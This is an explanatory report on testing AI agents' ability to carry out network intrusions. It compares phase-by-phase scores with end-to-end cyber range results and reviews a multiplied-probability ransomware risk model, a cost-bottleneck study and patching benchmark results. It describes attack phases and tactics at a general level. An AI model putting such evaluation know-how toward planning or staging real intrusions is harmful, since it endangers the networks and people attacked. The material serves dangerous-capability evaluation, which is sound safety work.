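# Checking aggregated phase scores against end-to-end cyber range results

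## Phase scores, composite predictions and range results

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that it can use over many steps without a person approving each one. Companies that build the most capable models, and the government institutes that test them, want to know whether such an agent could break into a computer network and complete an attack. The answer affects which safeguards a company applies. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, members' safety policies have converged on two cyber thresholds. One is whether a model lets people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and the other is whether a system can execute a whole attack with no human involved. Meta's version of the second threshold, for example, is the automated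 end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice.

Evaluators can test an agent end to end by building a simulated network, starting the agent at the network's edge and recording whether it reaches the objective. They can also test it on each stage of an attack separately and combine the scores into an estimate for the whole attack. Only measurement can show whether the two approaches agree, because an agent that handles each stage well separately may do much better or much worse than the estimate when the stages follow one another.

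### How an intrusion divides into phases

A phase is one stage of an attack that evaluators can test separately, such as gaining first access or moving to another machine. This way of dividing intrusions came from defenders and is older than AI testing. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2020) adapted the "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine to network intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a Lockheed Martin paper first published in 2011. Their Cyber Kill Chain has seven phases in a fixed order: reconnaissance (researching and choosing a target), weaponization (preparing the malicious file), delivery, exploitation (the attacker's code runs), installation (the attacker secures lasting access), command and control (a channel back to the attacker opens) and actions on objectives, such as copying data out of the network.

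The kill chain is called a chain because one deficiency anywhere interrupts the whole process, so a defender can stop an intrusion by blocking a single phase. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* still presents the model as a list of what adversaries must complete to reach their objective. Analysts can also use this list to estimate an attacker's chances. Since the attacker must complete every phase, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the chance that all the phases succeed.

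The other common vocabulary is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behavior that MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, began in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define a tactic as the attacker's reason for an action (obtaining credentials, for example) and a technique as the way the attacker achieves that goal. In October 2026, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) listed 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the catalogue for company networks. Older papers list 14 tactics because MITRE later split one of them, Defense Evasion, into two (*Updates*, April 2026).

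The difference between the two schemes that matters for combining scores is that Kill Chain phases follow a sequence and ATT&CK tactics do not. MITRE points out this lack of order, and also that a given intrusion may not include every tactic. Multiplying phase scores together requires a list of phases fixed in advance, all of them necessary. An evaluator who starts from ATT&CK has to build that list and decide how to handle tactics that recur, as movement between machines does in any attack that crosses several of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), whose risk model requires success at every step, openly lists these difficulties and handles them with simplifications.

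### What a phase test and a cyber range each measure

In a phase test, the evaluator prepares a starting state and asks the agent to complete one phase from there. If the phase is moving to another machine, the evaluator gives the agent working access to the previous machine. That access is an ideal input, meaning a correct result of the previous phase that the evaluator supplies and the agent did not have to produce. The phase score is the agent's result on that phase alone, usually the share of attempts that succeed.

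Many scores of this kind come from capture-the-flag exercises, self-contained security puzzles in which the agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. These exercises are easy to grade, and evaluators can make them harder as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum also lists their weaknesses. The exercise tells the agent exactly what to pursue, which a real attacker would have to work out. Some solutions are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Developers also use different scaffolds (some papers call them harnesses), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. Without a common standard for scaffolds, scores from different developers are hard to compare.

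A cyber range is a simulated network where evaluators can safely run and score attacks. The measure here is end-to-end success, the share of runs in which the agent gets from the starting point to the final objective. At each step, the agent has to work with its own earlier results, which may include a partial map of the network, a fragile connection or a wrong guess about which machine matters. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of security tests for agents, contrasts single challenges with ranges that test whether an agent can orchestrate a chain of actions across connected machines.

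Ranges reveal failures that separate puzzles would miss. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges that resets the simulated systems between runs, found that frontier AI systems could complete a non-trivial fraction of realistic tasks, including some that required getting past the first machine. But they also overlooked hidden points of entry, gave unstable results across repeated runs, and failed multi-step chains after the initial break-in. Ranges also have limitations. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they share the scaffold problem and may contain no defenders, so success on an undefended range is weaker evidence about a monitored company network than it looks.

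Evaluators can learn more from a range run than whether the agent succeeded if they build in checkpoints, which are intermediate states they can verify during the run. Checkpoints let them calculate a conditional phase score, the success rate on a phase among runs that completed the earlier phases. Suppose an agent gains initial access in 12 of 20 runs and reaches a second machine in 9 of those 12. Its conditional score on the second phase is 9 out of 12, or 75%, although only 45% of all runs reached the second machine.

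Although ranges measure what evaluators care about, evaluators also test phases separately, largely because ranges are expensive. The Frontier Model Forum observes that evaluations differ substantially in the resources they demand, and a range requires someone to build and maintain an entire network, then pay for an agent to work through it from the beginning each time. Range runs also reveal little when success is rare. If an agent completes one attack in fifty, a dozen runs will probably all fail, and those failures don't distinguish an agent that nearly succeeds from one that has no chance. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives this problem as the reason for the "milestone method", in which evaluators divide a dangerous task into ordered milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each and run it a few times there. Phase tests also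 show where an agent gets stuck. Some evaluators use both methods, as the UK AI Security Institute does with its ranges and isolated tasks.

The same method has been used outside security. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to build the tallest possible two-block tower from noisy measurements of the blocks. It tested the parts of the job separately, including height estimation, predicted how well each model would do on the whole job if it fully used those abilities, and compared the prediction with the model's actual performance. The paper interpreted a shortfall as a sign that the model had abilities it wasn't using. A cyber evaluator can interpret a range result below the phase scores the same way only if the prediction is sound.

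### From phase scores to a composite prediction

A composite prediction is an estimate of whole-attack success computed from phase scores. The natural way to compute one starts from the chain rule of probability. For an attack with n phases,

P(all) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(n given all before it).

This is always true and assumes nothing about how the phases relate. But every factor after the first is a conditional phase score, and evaluators who have run only isolated tests don't have those. They have the isolated scores, call them s₁ to sₙ, and they put these in the empty places:

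predicted P(all) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × … × sₙ.

Multiplying isolated phase scores gives the correct whole-attack success rate if each score equals the conditional score it replaces. Otherwise the product is wrong, unless overestimates and underestimates happen to cancel out. Small discrepancies compound across phases. For example, five phases with isolated scores of 0.8 give a predicted success rate of 0.33. If the four later phases each score 10% lower in a real run, at 0.72, the rate falls to about 0.21.

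Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the corresponding step in their analysis the transport assumption. They want an upper limit on risk, so the assumption can be weaker than equality. It requires success measured from prepared states to be at least as high as success in deployment, whatever has happened so far in the run. They say plainly that testing from prepared states does not check this assumption, so it has to be justified some other way.

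The five phases at 0.8 can illustrate how much room for error there is. These scores are invented, and every figure below for this example is calculated from them. If success on each phase is independent of success on the others, the attack succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which is the independence product. This probability can change if the phase averages stay at 0.8 but the failures follow a different pattern.

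| How failures fall across runs | Each phase on average | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Every run fails exactly one phase, a different one in each fifth of the runs | 0.8 | 0 |
| Failures are independent | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Half the networks are easy (1.0 on every phase), half hard (0.6 on every phase) | 0.8 | 0.54 |
| One fifth of the runs fail every phase, the rest fail none | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The top and bottom rows show the limits on joint success. It can be no higher than the lowest phase score and no lower than the sum of the scores minus (n − 1), where n is the number of phases, or zero if that is negative. Five phases at 0.8 sum to 4, so the lower limit is zero. The limits narrow as scores rise. With five phases at 0.95, the success rate for the whole attack lies between 0.75 and 0.95, and would be 0.77 if the phases were independent. Phase scores near 1 therefore constrain the whole-attack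 success rate fairly tightly, but middling scores constrain it very little without an assumption about how failures cluster.

These limits assume that each phase succeeds as often in the range as it did in isolation, which may not be true. The upper limit, which is the lowest phase score, provides a check on this assumption. If the end-to-end success rate exceeds it by more than chance would explain, at least one phase must have succeeded more often in the range than in its own test, because clustered failures alone can't raise the end-to-end rate above the lowest phase score.

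In the half-easy, half-hard row, the agent always succeeds on an easy network and completes all five phases on a hard one 0.6⁵ of the time, or about 8%. Its average success rate is therefore 54%. The phases are independent within any single network, and the isolated scores are accurate averages, yet the product of those averages is 21 percentage points too low.

The reason is that runs on easy networks are more likely to get through each phase. They make up half of the runs at the start, 62.5% of those still going after the first phase, and nearly 89% by the fifth. The conditional phase scores therefore rise from 0.80 to 0.85, 0.89, 0.93 and 0.95, and multiplying those does give 0.54. Variation that makes a network easier or harder in all its phases at once can only push whole-attack success above the product of the average phase scores.

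An average necessarily hides this kind of variation. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) make the general point about agent benchmarks in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, using an example with two tasks. An agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of the cases and 80% of the time on the other. Its mean pass rate is 35%, which describes neither task. An evaluator who publishes only the mean for each phase leaves out the information needed for a good composite prediction. Publishing phase scores for each network would let readers multiply within each network before averaging, which gives the right answer in the network example.

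### Three sources of mismatch

An interaction effect is a change in success on a phase caused by what came before it, with model, scaffold and budget held fixed. In an example from Murray and colleagues, an attacker who has found a method for moving from one machine to the next may be able to reuse it, making later moves more likely to succeed than the first. An isolated test of a later move would underestimate its chance of success because the agent starts without that experience. Earlier phases can also reduce later success. An agent may pass the first phase with an incomplete list of machines, then search in the wrong place during the second. A phase test that gives the agent an ideal input would miss this failure.

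A shared cause is a factor that makes several phases succeed or fail together, such as an unfamiliar system or a refusal. Suppose a model refuses to take part in one run out of five and otherwise completes every phase. Each phase, tested separately, scores 0.8. The whole attack also succeeds 0.8 of the time, but multiplying the scores of five phases predicts 0.33 (arithmetic). The refusal affects every phase, without any phase influencing another. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the same structure to show that accurate average scores aren't enough for their guarantee. They imagine a hidden switch that is on with probability r. Every attempt succeeds if the switch is on and fails if it is off. Each of two milestones then has a score of r, and a run through both also succeeds with probability r, but multiplying the scores gives r². At r = 0.5, the prediction is half the true value (arithmetic).

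The scaffolding gap is the part of the mismatch between predicted and actual success that disappears when evaluators change only the scaffold. Suppose phase scores predict 60% success on a range, but the agent achieves 30%. The evaluators find that the scaffold discards old output, including passwords, during long runs. They give the agent a persistent notebook, and success rises to 50%. The scaffolding gap was therefore 20 of the 30 missing points, and the remaining 10 need another explanation.

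The scaffold also includes limits on retries, which can affect the result more than anything else. A phase score of 0.8 normally refers to one attempt. Suppose the range lets the agent try each phase twice, keeping its progress, and a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. Each phase then succeeds 96% of the time, and the five-phase attack succeeds 82% of the time. If any failure instead sends the agent back to the beginning, and it gets two complete runs, the attack succeeds 55% of the time. Multiplying the one-attempt scores gives 33% in both cases. All these percentages are calculated from the 0.8 score.

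Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that saved progress matters even more when success is rare. For k milestones, each with a small success probability p, and a total of B attempts at single milestones, the chance of finishing is about B × pᵏ if every failure wipes out all progress, and about (B × p)ᵏ / k! if the agent keeps its progress. The chance therefore grows in proportion to B in the first case and to Bᵏ in the second. They apply this comparison to a record of ten failures and no successes at each of four milestones. If the transport assumption holds, that record supports, with 97.5% confidence, the claim that the agent would finish at most 1% of the time over up to 169 attempts when failures wipe out progress, but over only up to 10 attempts when progress is kept.

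The scaffolding gap and the interaction effect can overlap. An agent may reach the third phase with its working memory full of output from the first two, then fail a task that it completes easily from a clean start. This is an interaction effect, because the earlier phases lowered its success while the scaffold stayed the same. If a scaffold that summarizes old output prevents the failure, the same lost points also count as scaffolding gap. Evaluators who measure both therefore can't expect the sum to equal the mismatch. The scaffold can also contain a shared cause, such as a tool that several phases need and that is broken in some runs.

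### How many runs a comparison needs

All of this assumes that there is a real mismatch to explain. Range runs are expensive, so evaluators do few of them, and the resulting success rates are imprecise. If an agent completes 3 of 10 range runs, the exact 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of true success rates that the result can't rule out at the usual standard, is about 7% to 65% (arithmetic). That interval includes both the 33% that independence predicts for the five-phase example and the 54% that follows from a mix of easy and hard networks, so this result can't distinguish between them. Even if all ten runs failed, the interval would extend up to about 31% (arithmetic).

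Distinguishing a predicted 0.33 from a true rate of 0.50 takes roughly 60 end-to-end runs (arithmetic). This figure assumes the conventional 5% significance level (the chance of rejecting a correct prediction) and 80% power (the chance of detecting the difference if the true rate is 0.50). The 17-point gap in this example is fairly large. Smaller gaps need far more runs, because the number grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference.

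The figure of sixty is also optimistic because it assumes the prediction is exact. Phase scores have sampling error, which carries over into their product. With ten attempts at each of five phases whose true score is 0.8, the product has a calculated standard error of about 0.12, so a composite prediction could easily be 0.2 or 0.45 even if the method is sound.

Then there is the matter of what the runs are spread over. Milletarì and Kundu separate two kinds of variation: an agent's results differ between repeated runs on the same task, and its underlying chance of success differs between tasks. If an evaluator draws M tasks at random from some larger population and runs each N times, the variance of the average success rate is

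(variance between tasks + average variance within a task) / M,

where the within-task part shrinks as N grows and the between-task part does not. Treat each network as a task and apply this to the mix of easy and hard networks. With ten networks and one run on each, the standard error of end-to-end success is about 0.16. Ten runs on each, a hundred in all, bring it down only to about 0.15 (arithmetic). The extra ninety runs buy almost nothing, because nearly all the uncertainty lies in which networks the evaluator happened to draw. Sixty runs on a single network from that population would give a success rate near 100% or near 8%, and a narrow confidence interval around either one, when the true rate across the population is 54%.

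## A risk model that multiplies the probabilities of attack steps

In December 2025, a team led by SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, published nine models of the damage attackers could do with help from AI. For each model, the team (Murray et al.) divides an attack into steps, has experts estimate the probability of each step, and multiplies the probabilities to get a composite prediction. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general approach as combining scenario building with risk quantification.

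The attackers in these models are people who use an AI system. Experts estimate the probabilities for those people, informed by benchmark results, without having an agent attempt the steps. This limits which cyber range results can confirm or contradict the models.

### Choosing a scenario and its tactics

A scenario combines an actor, a target and a method of attack. The team classified actors on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND, which runs from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). They kept combinations that were common in past attacks, realistic and likely to benefit from AI, and dropped near-duplicates. The nine remaining scenarios range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs.

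One of the nine is ransomware against small businesses. A group of about ten professionals, with roughly $1 million in resources, attacks companies of 75 to 250 employees through their public-facing web applications. The group copies and encrypts a company's data so it can demand money both for restoring the files and for keeping them private, which is called double extortion. It seeks about $100,000 per victim.

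The team then checked whether failing at each of the 14 ATT&CK tactics of the time would make the whole attack fail, and left out any tactic with no clear way for that to happen. They sometimes set the probability of success at reconnaissance to 100%, because an attack that fails there never starts, which the model represents as fewer attempts. They sometimes also left out defense evasion, because the probabilities of other tactics already included the chance of getting caught.

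These choices avoid counting the same failure twice, but they make the model harder to compare with phase scores. If the model fixes reconnaissance at 100%, there is no factor for an agent's reconnaissance test score to replace. The benefit of good reconnaissance is spread across the probabilities for later tactics.

The model divides some tactics further into techniques, mainly where AI might help with one technique more than another. It combines the techniques using three rules. The probabilities in this example are invented.

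| Rule | When it applies | Result for techniques at 0.6 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The attack needs both techniques | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| OR | Either technique is enough, and the attacker can try both | 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.80 |
| CHOICE | Either technique is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 0.6 or 0.5, depending on the choice |

The AND and OR results assume that the techniques succeed or fail independently. If the second technique works only on networks where the first also works, the AND result is 0.5 and the OR result is 0.6 (arithmetic). Assuming independence therefore makes the AND estimate too low and the OR estimate too high, and a model that uses both rules can make both errors at once.

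### From benchmark results to probabilities

For each tactic, the team first estimated a baseline probability of success without useful AI, using incident data, case studies and expert review. The experts then estimated how AI would change that probability. They gave a separate estimate for each of several benchmark tasks, assuming each time that the attackers' AI could solve that task and every easier one.

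The tasks came from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench consists of real software flaws from bug bounty programs, which pay people to report flaws. The researchers generally used Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve exploiting software in live use.

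Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make estimates for the small-business ransomware scenario, and nine accepted. The scenario has ten factors, including the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and each factor came with five benchmark tasks. Each expert therefore made 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts discussed their answers online and then estimated again. To save effort, the team didn't ask about factors with a baseline of 85% or more.

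In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about a single step, in which criminals targeting a very large company create and deploy malware. Experts raised the probability from a baseline of 25% to 30–35% for attackers with the AI models of the time, and to 40–65% for attackers with a model that could solve all of Cybench. If nothing else changed, the whole attack would become 1.2 to 1.4 times as likely in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely in the second (our calculation). The researchers discarded the responses of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

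In the ransomware study, the experts' reasoning differed a lot from one success probability to the next.

| Factor | Estimates as benchmark tasks got harder | Reasoning or disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Flat, then a jump, then flat again | The harder tasks involve exploiting flaws, which can itself provide access |
| Execution | Fairly steady rise | AI may help weak groups more than established ones |
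| Privilege escalation | Slight rise | The victim's security setup may matter more than the attacker's skill |
| Lateral movement | Large spread between experts | Long trial and error may succeed, or may raise alarms |
| Impact | Flat, then a sharp rise | An attacker who gets this far usually knows the system well |
| Financial theft | Strong disagreement | A model that is good at coding may or may not be good at negotiating a ransom |

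Human experts estimated the effect of AI in this scenario only. For the other eight, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different experts. When the team compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The comparison shows that the two methods give similar probabilities, but not that either method is accurate.

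The experts' answers also need to be matched to a benchmark level, but real systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench agent that the team knew of in late 2025 had solved five tasks, which the team had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113 and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved two of those 14 and three harder ones. The team acknowledges that the procedure is imperfect. The experts' probabilities therefore describe an idealized AI system, which may have different strengths from any system that evaluators can test on a range.

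### Multiplying and sampling

Let B be the benchmark level and s₁ to sₙ the events that the attacker succeeds at each tactic. The model's estimate is

P(attack succeeds) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × P(s₃ | s₂, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B).

The vertical bar means "given". The expected annual damage is this result multiplied by the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year and the damage per successful attack.

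The team used ranges instead of single numbers. They fitted a curve to each expert's best guess and plausible range, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each repetition picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values.

Drawing all the values from one expert matters because some experts may rate attackers' chances highly for every tactic. Suppose one expert gives 0.4 for each of five tactics and another gives 0.8. If the team averaged the experts' scores first, each tactic would get 0.6 and the product would be about 0.08. Multiplying each expert's scores separately and then averaging the products gives about 0.17, more than twice as much.

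The spread of the simulated results reflects how uncertain the experts are about the average, not how much success varies from company to company. The result on a single simulated network could therefore fall far outside the spread without contradicting the model.

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. It was lower for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The language model that supplied these estimates predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the averages. Multiplying the factors turned small decreases in several of them into a large decrease in estimated damage. Whether a composite prediction goes up or down can therefore depend on how the estimators express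 their uncertainty.

### When conditioning on the previous tactic is enough

The chain rule requires the probability that each tactic succeeds given success at all earlier tactics, but this formula conditions only on success at the previous one. Murray and colleagues argue that the two are equivalent for estimating overall success, because the attack fails if any tactic fails.

They are equivalent if success at one tactic implies success at all the earlier tactics. For example, if an attacker can reach the second machine only through the first, then "reached the second machine" already implies "broke into the first", and adding that condition doesn't change the probability. The shortcut also works if the earlier tactics make no further difference once the result of the previous one is known. In other cases it can fail, even though the attack needs every tactic.

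Double extortion can provide a counterexample. Suppose that an attack counts as successful only if the group copies the data (step 1), gains administrator privileges (step 2) and encrypts the files (step 3). The order of the factors needn't match the order of events, as the team points out. Here are 100 invented attacks:

| | Data theft succeeds | Data theft fails |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 50 | 50 |
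| Privileges gained | 40 | 40 |
| Privileges gained and files encrypted | 36 | 4 |

All three steps succeed in 36 of the 100 attacks, so the true success rate is 36%. The formula gives 20%, which is the product of 0.5 for data theft, 0.8 for gaining privileges given data theft, and 0.5 for encryption given privileges. The last factor is 0.5 because 40 of the 80 attacks that gained privileges went on to encrypt the files.

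The error comes from the last factor. Among attacks that had gained privileges *and* copied the data, 90% encrypted the files. This could happen if poorly monitored companies are easy victims of both theft and encryption. The formula can also overestimate the true rate. If data theft usually sets off an alarm that prevents encryption, the last row might be 4 and 36. The true rate would then be 4%, but the formula would still give 20%.

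The published estimates may not have this problem, depending on what the experts imagined. Some experts put the probability for the impact tactic near 100% because an attacker who had completed all the previous steps would know the system well. They were estimating the conditional probability that the chain rule requires, regardless of what the formula specified. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues had defined each probability as conditional on completing the prior steps, which removes the problem without extra work.

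In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. They consider the common assumption that steps are independent rarely justified. Fixing the benchmark level B accounts for some of the dependence, because each expert knows how capable the AI is at every step, but it does not account for differences between victims. Attacks that reach the later steps are disproportionately attacks on easy targets, so an expert who pictures the same typical company throughout will give later probabilities that are too low.

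Two of the limitations that Murray and colleagues concede also result from how much an expert can be expected to keep in mind. The model treats each tactic as either a success or a failure, although an attacker may get in but leave traces that cause trouble later. If an attack uses a tactic several times, the expert gives one joint probability for all the uses.

The multiplication can still be correct despite both simplifications, because an expert can average over clean and messy entries and allow for practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack requires three moves between machines. The first succeeds half the time, and each later one succeeds 90% of the time because the attacker reuses the method. The correct joint probability is 0.41, but someone who cubes the first probability gets 0.13. The model can use the correct figure, but the expert has to work it out, often without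 being told how many moves there are.

### Which range results would test the model

Murray and colleagues discuss twenty limitations, and they do not report comparing a predicted success rate with the results of complete attacks. They acknowledge that neither benchmark covers social engineering, the manipulation of people, so the experts had to extrapolate from technical puzzles for those steps. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

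They defend publishing the numbers because experts can then see exactly where they disagree and refine the estimates together. The ransomware workshop supports this. A general rating of "high risk" would have hidden the disagreement about whether a model that writes good code can also negotiate a ransom, a question that can be studied separately. But experts can also agree on a wrong number, and discussion among them won't reveal the error.

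Jackson and colleagues, who include several of the SaferAI team, explain that outside checks of AI risk models are scarce because the catastrophes the models describe haven't happened and data on lesser incidents is poor. Flood models, by contrast, can be compared with flood records. They suggest validating parts of a model when the whole can't be tested. A cyber range could test the success probability, at least for the technical steps, but not the number of attackers or a victim's willingness to pay.

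In a direct test of the ransomware model, human teams with roughly the skills and budget of the scenario's group would attack simulated small-company networks with the defenses such companies usually have. Some teams would use an AI system of known benchmark level, and others would work without AI. Checkpoints would provide a conditional phase score for each tactic, which could be compared with the experts' probabilities. The overall success rate could be compared with the product of the technical factors.

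This would be expensive because, by a standard sample-size calculation, the study would need about 290 attacks in each group to detect a rise in overall success from 20% to 30%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Murray and colleagues describe controlled studies with and without AI as ideal, but costly and in some cases infeasible in practice.

Most range evaluations put an AI agent on the network by itself. If the agent fails, that doesn't show that the model's estimate is too high, because a skilled person might have supplied whatever the agent lacked. If the agent's success rate is well above the estimate, and the networks, the defenses and the AI's benchmark level match the scenario, the estimate would be too low, because attackers with access to that agent could run it and should do at least as well.

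A range can test the previous-tactic shortcut only if it allows some steps to succeed after others have failed, as in the extortion example. On a network where each step is reachable only through the one before, the shortcut is correct by construction.

### Google DeepMind's search for costly phases

Phase results can also inform a judgment about attacks without being multiplied together. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) examine where AI could reduce the time, money or expertise that attacks require. They reason that some phases have held attackers back because they require so much of these, and that AI matters most if it removes those obstacles.

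To find the expensive phases, the researchers had ten of Google's offensive security experts estimate the cost of repeating thirteen major historical attacks. The experts assumed a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. They estimated working days and direct expenses for every phase of the Cyber Kill Chain, and the researchers converted the days into dollars. Any phase that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources counted as a bottleneck. Weaponization was the most expensive phase, at 36% of the total on average, followed by reconnaissance at 19%. Exploitation took about 10% and installation 3%.

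The researchers then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since superseded, on 50 unpublished challenges chosen to cover the bottlenecks. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), 30% on malware development, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities.

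Multiplying these four rates would give 0.08%, but that number would mean little because the four skills aren't successive steps of one attack, the challenges differ in difficulty, and some challenges involve a whole simulated network and combine several skills. Rodriguez and colleagues instead mapped the results to phases where AI might reduce costs, and concluded that the model could not yet give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

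A model that adds costs across phases can rank the same improvements differently from one that multiplies probabilities. In SaferAI's model, doubling the success probability of any one tactic doubles the probability of the whole attack. In a cost estimate, improving one phase can save no more than that phase's share of the total. Halving the cost of weaponization would make the average attack 18% cheaper, while eliminating the cost of exploitation would save only 10% (calculated from the phases' shares).

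The weak point of the cost approach is inferring savings from a solve rate. An AI system that solves 40% of operational security challenges might save an attacker weeks of work or almost none, depending on how long it takes to notice and fix the failures in the other 60%. Evaluators could measure the savings directly on a range by recording the hours and money that people spend on each phase of a complete attack, with and without AI. If people saved time in weaponization but spent it later fixing faulty tools, the phase results would have overstated the benefit.

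Evaluators could also use a range to check whether a supposed bottleneck limits an attack. They could give some teams an ideal input, such as the finished result of the weaponization phase, and compare them with teams that have to produce it themselves. If cost and success barely differed between the two groups, weaponization wouldn't be the bottleneck on that network.

Testing an agent running alone provides weaker evidence about how much effort each phase takes human attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues observed that Gemini often made small syntax errors and got stuck repeating minor variations of a failed approach, especially in tasks with many steps. Such an agent might stall in a phase that people find easy. This would show that human effort is a poor guide to where agents fail, but human attackers might still save the most effort on weaponization. The broader conclusion about breakthrough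 capabilities is easier to refute, because repeated end-to-end success by the same model on a realistic, defended network would contradict it. Failure on the range would be consistent with that conclusion, but could also result from a scaffold that prevented the model from using abilities it had.

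## CyberGym-E2E: two phases measured separately and together

The simplest check on multiplied phase scores uses a task with only two phases. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the source code of real programs and asked them to find a security flaw and then write a patch (a code change that repairs the flaw). It also tested patching alone, with the flaw supplied. Multiplying the rate of finding flaws by the patch-only success rate predicts how often agents will do both, and this composite prediction can be compared with how often the same agents did.

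CyberGym-E2E is a software benchmark, not a cyber range. It has no simulated network, no defenders and no movement between machines, and its second phase is defensive. If the predicted scores matched the results here, that wouldn't show that the same method works for intrusions. The benchmark is useful because it isolates the multiplication step and has hundreds of tasks, whereas a range evaluation may have ten runs.

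### The task and its four stages

Each task contains a version of an open-source program, usually written in C or C++, with a known memory error. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which tests programs by feeding them unusual inputs, found the error, and the program's maintainers later fixed it. In the end-to-end setting, the agent gets the code and the tools to build it, but no information about the flaw. It must produce an input that crashes the program, which proves that a flaw exists, and then write a patch.

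The median program has about 613,000 lines of code, and the median fix by the maintainers changed seven lines, so finding the flaw often means searching a very large codebase for a small mistake.

Shi and colleagues score each run in four stages, and a run can pass a stage only if it passed all the earlier ones.

| Stage | What the run must achieve |
|---|---|
| S1 | The agent's input crashes the original program |
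| S2 | The same input no longer crashes the patched program |
| S3 | The patched program still passes tests written by its developers |
| S4 | The patch also stops the crash caused by the known flaw |

A run that passes S3 counts as a success. S4 is a diagnostic that shows whether the agent repaired the flaw the benchmark was built around.

In the patch-only setting, the agent receives an input that triggers the known flaw and a log showing where the program crashed, which together are the ideal input for this phase.

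The first version of *CyberGym-E2E* had 615 tasks from 120 projects. Each run ended after 90 minutes or $10 of model use, whichever came first. Agents could check their work with a supplied script and try again, so the scores measure success within these time and spending limits rather than on a single attempt.

### Predicted and actual success

The table shows results on the 615 tasks, in percent. The predictions and the last column are calculated from the published rates. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are scaffolds from the models' developers, and OpenHands is an open-source alternative.

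| Model and scaffold | Found a flaw (S1) | Patch-only | Predicted success | Actual success (S3) | Patched after finding a flaw (S3 ÷ S1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 24.9 | 82.3 | 20.5 | 19.2 | 77 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 18.1 | 77.4 | 14.0 | 10.6 | 59 |
| Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 9.3 | 68.9 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 30.2 | 58.5 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 29.6 | 77.6 | 23.0 | 22.6 | 76 |

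Every prediction is within 3.4 percentage points of the end-to-end result, and the one for Gemini 3 Pro is almost exact. But this test is easier than it looks, because the patch-only rate is the only input from a separate experiment. The discovery rate comes from the end-to-end runs themselves, so any prediction error must come from patching.

The last column, the conditional phase score for patching, shows this error directly. Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code patched 77% of the flaws it was given but only 59% of those it found. The prediction multiplies this 19-point difference by a discovery rate of 18.1%, so it is only 3.4 points too high, but in relative terms that is about a third. By a rough significance test that treats tasks as independent, two differences in the table are unlikely to be due to chance: Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code patched less often after finding a flaw itself, and GPT-5.2-Codex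 patched more often.

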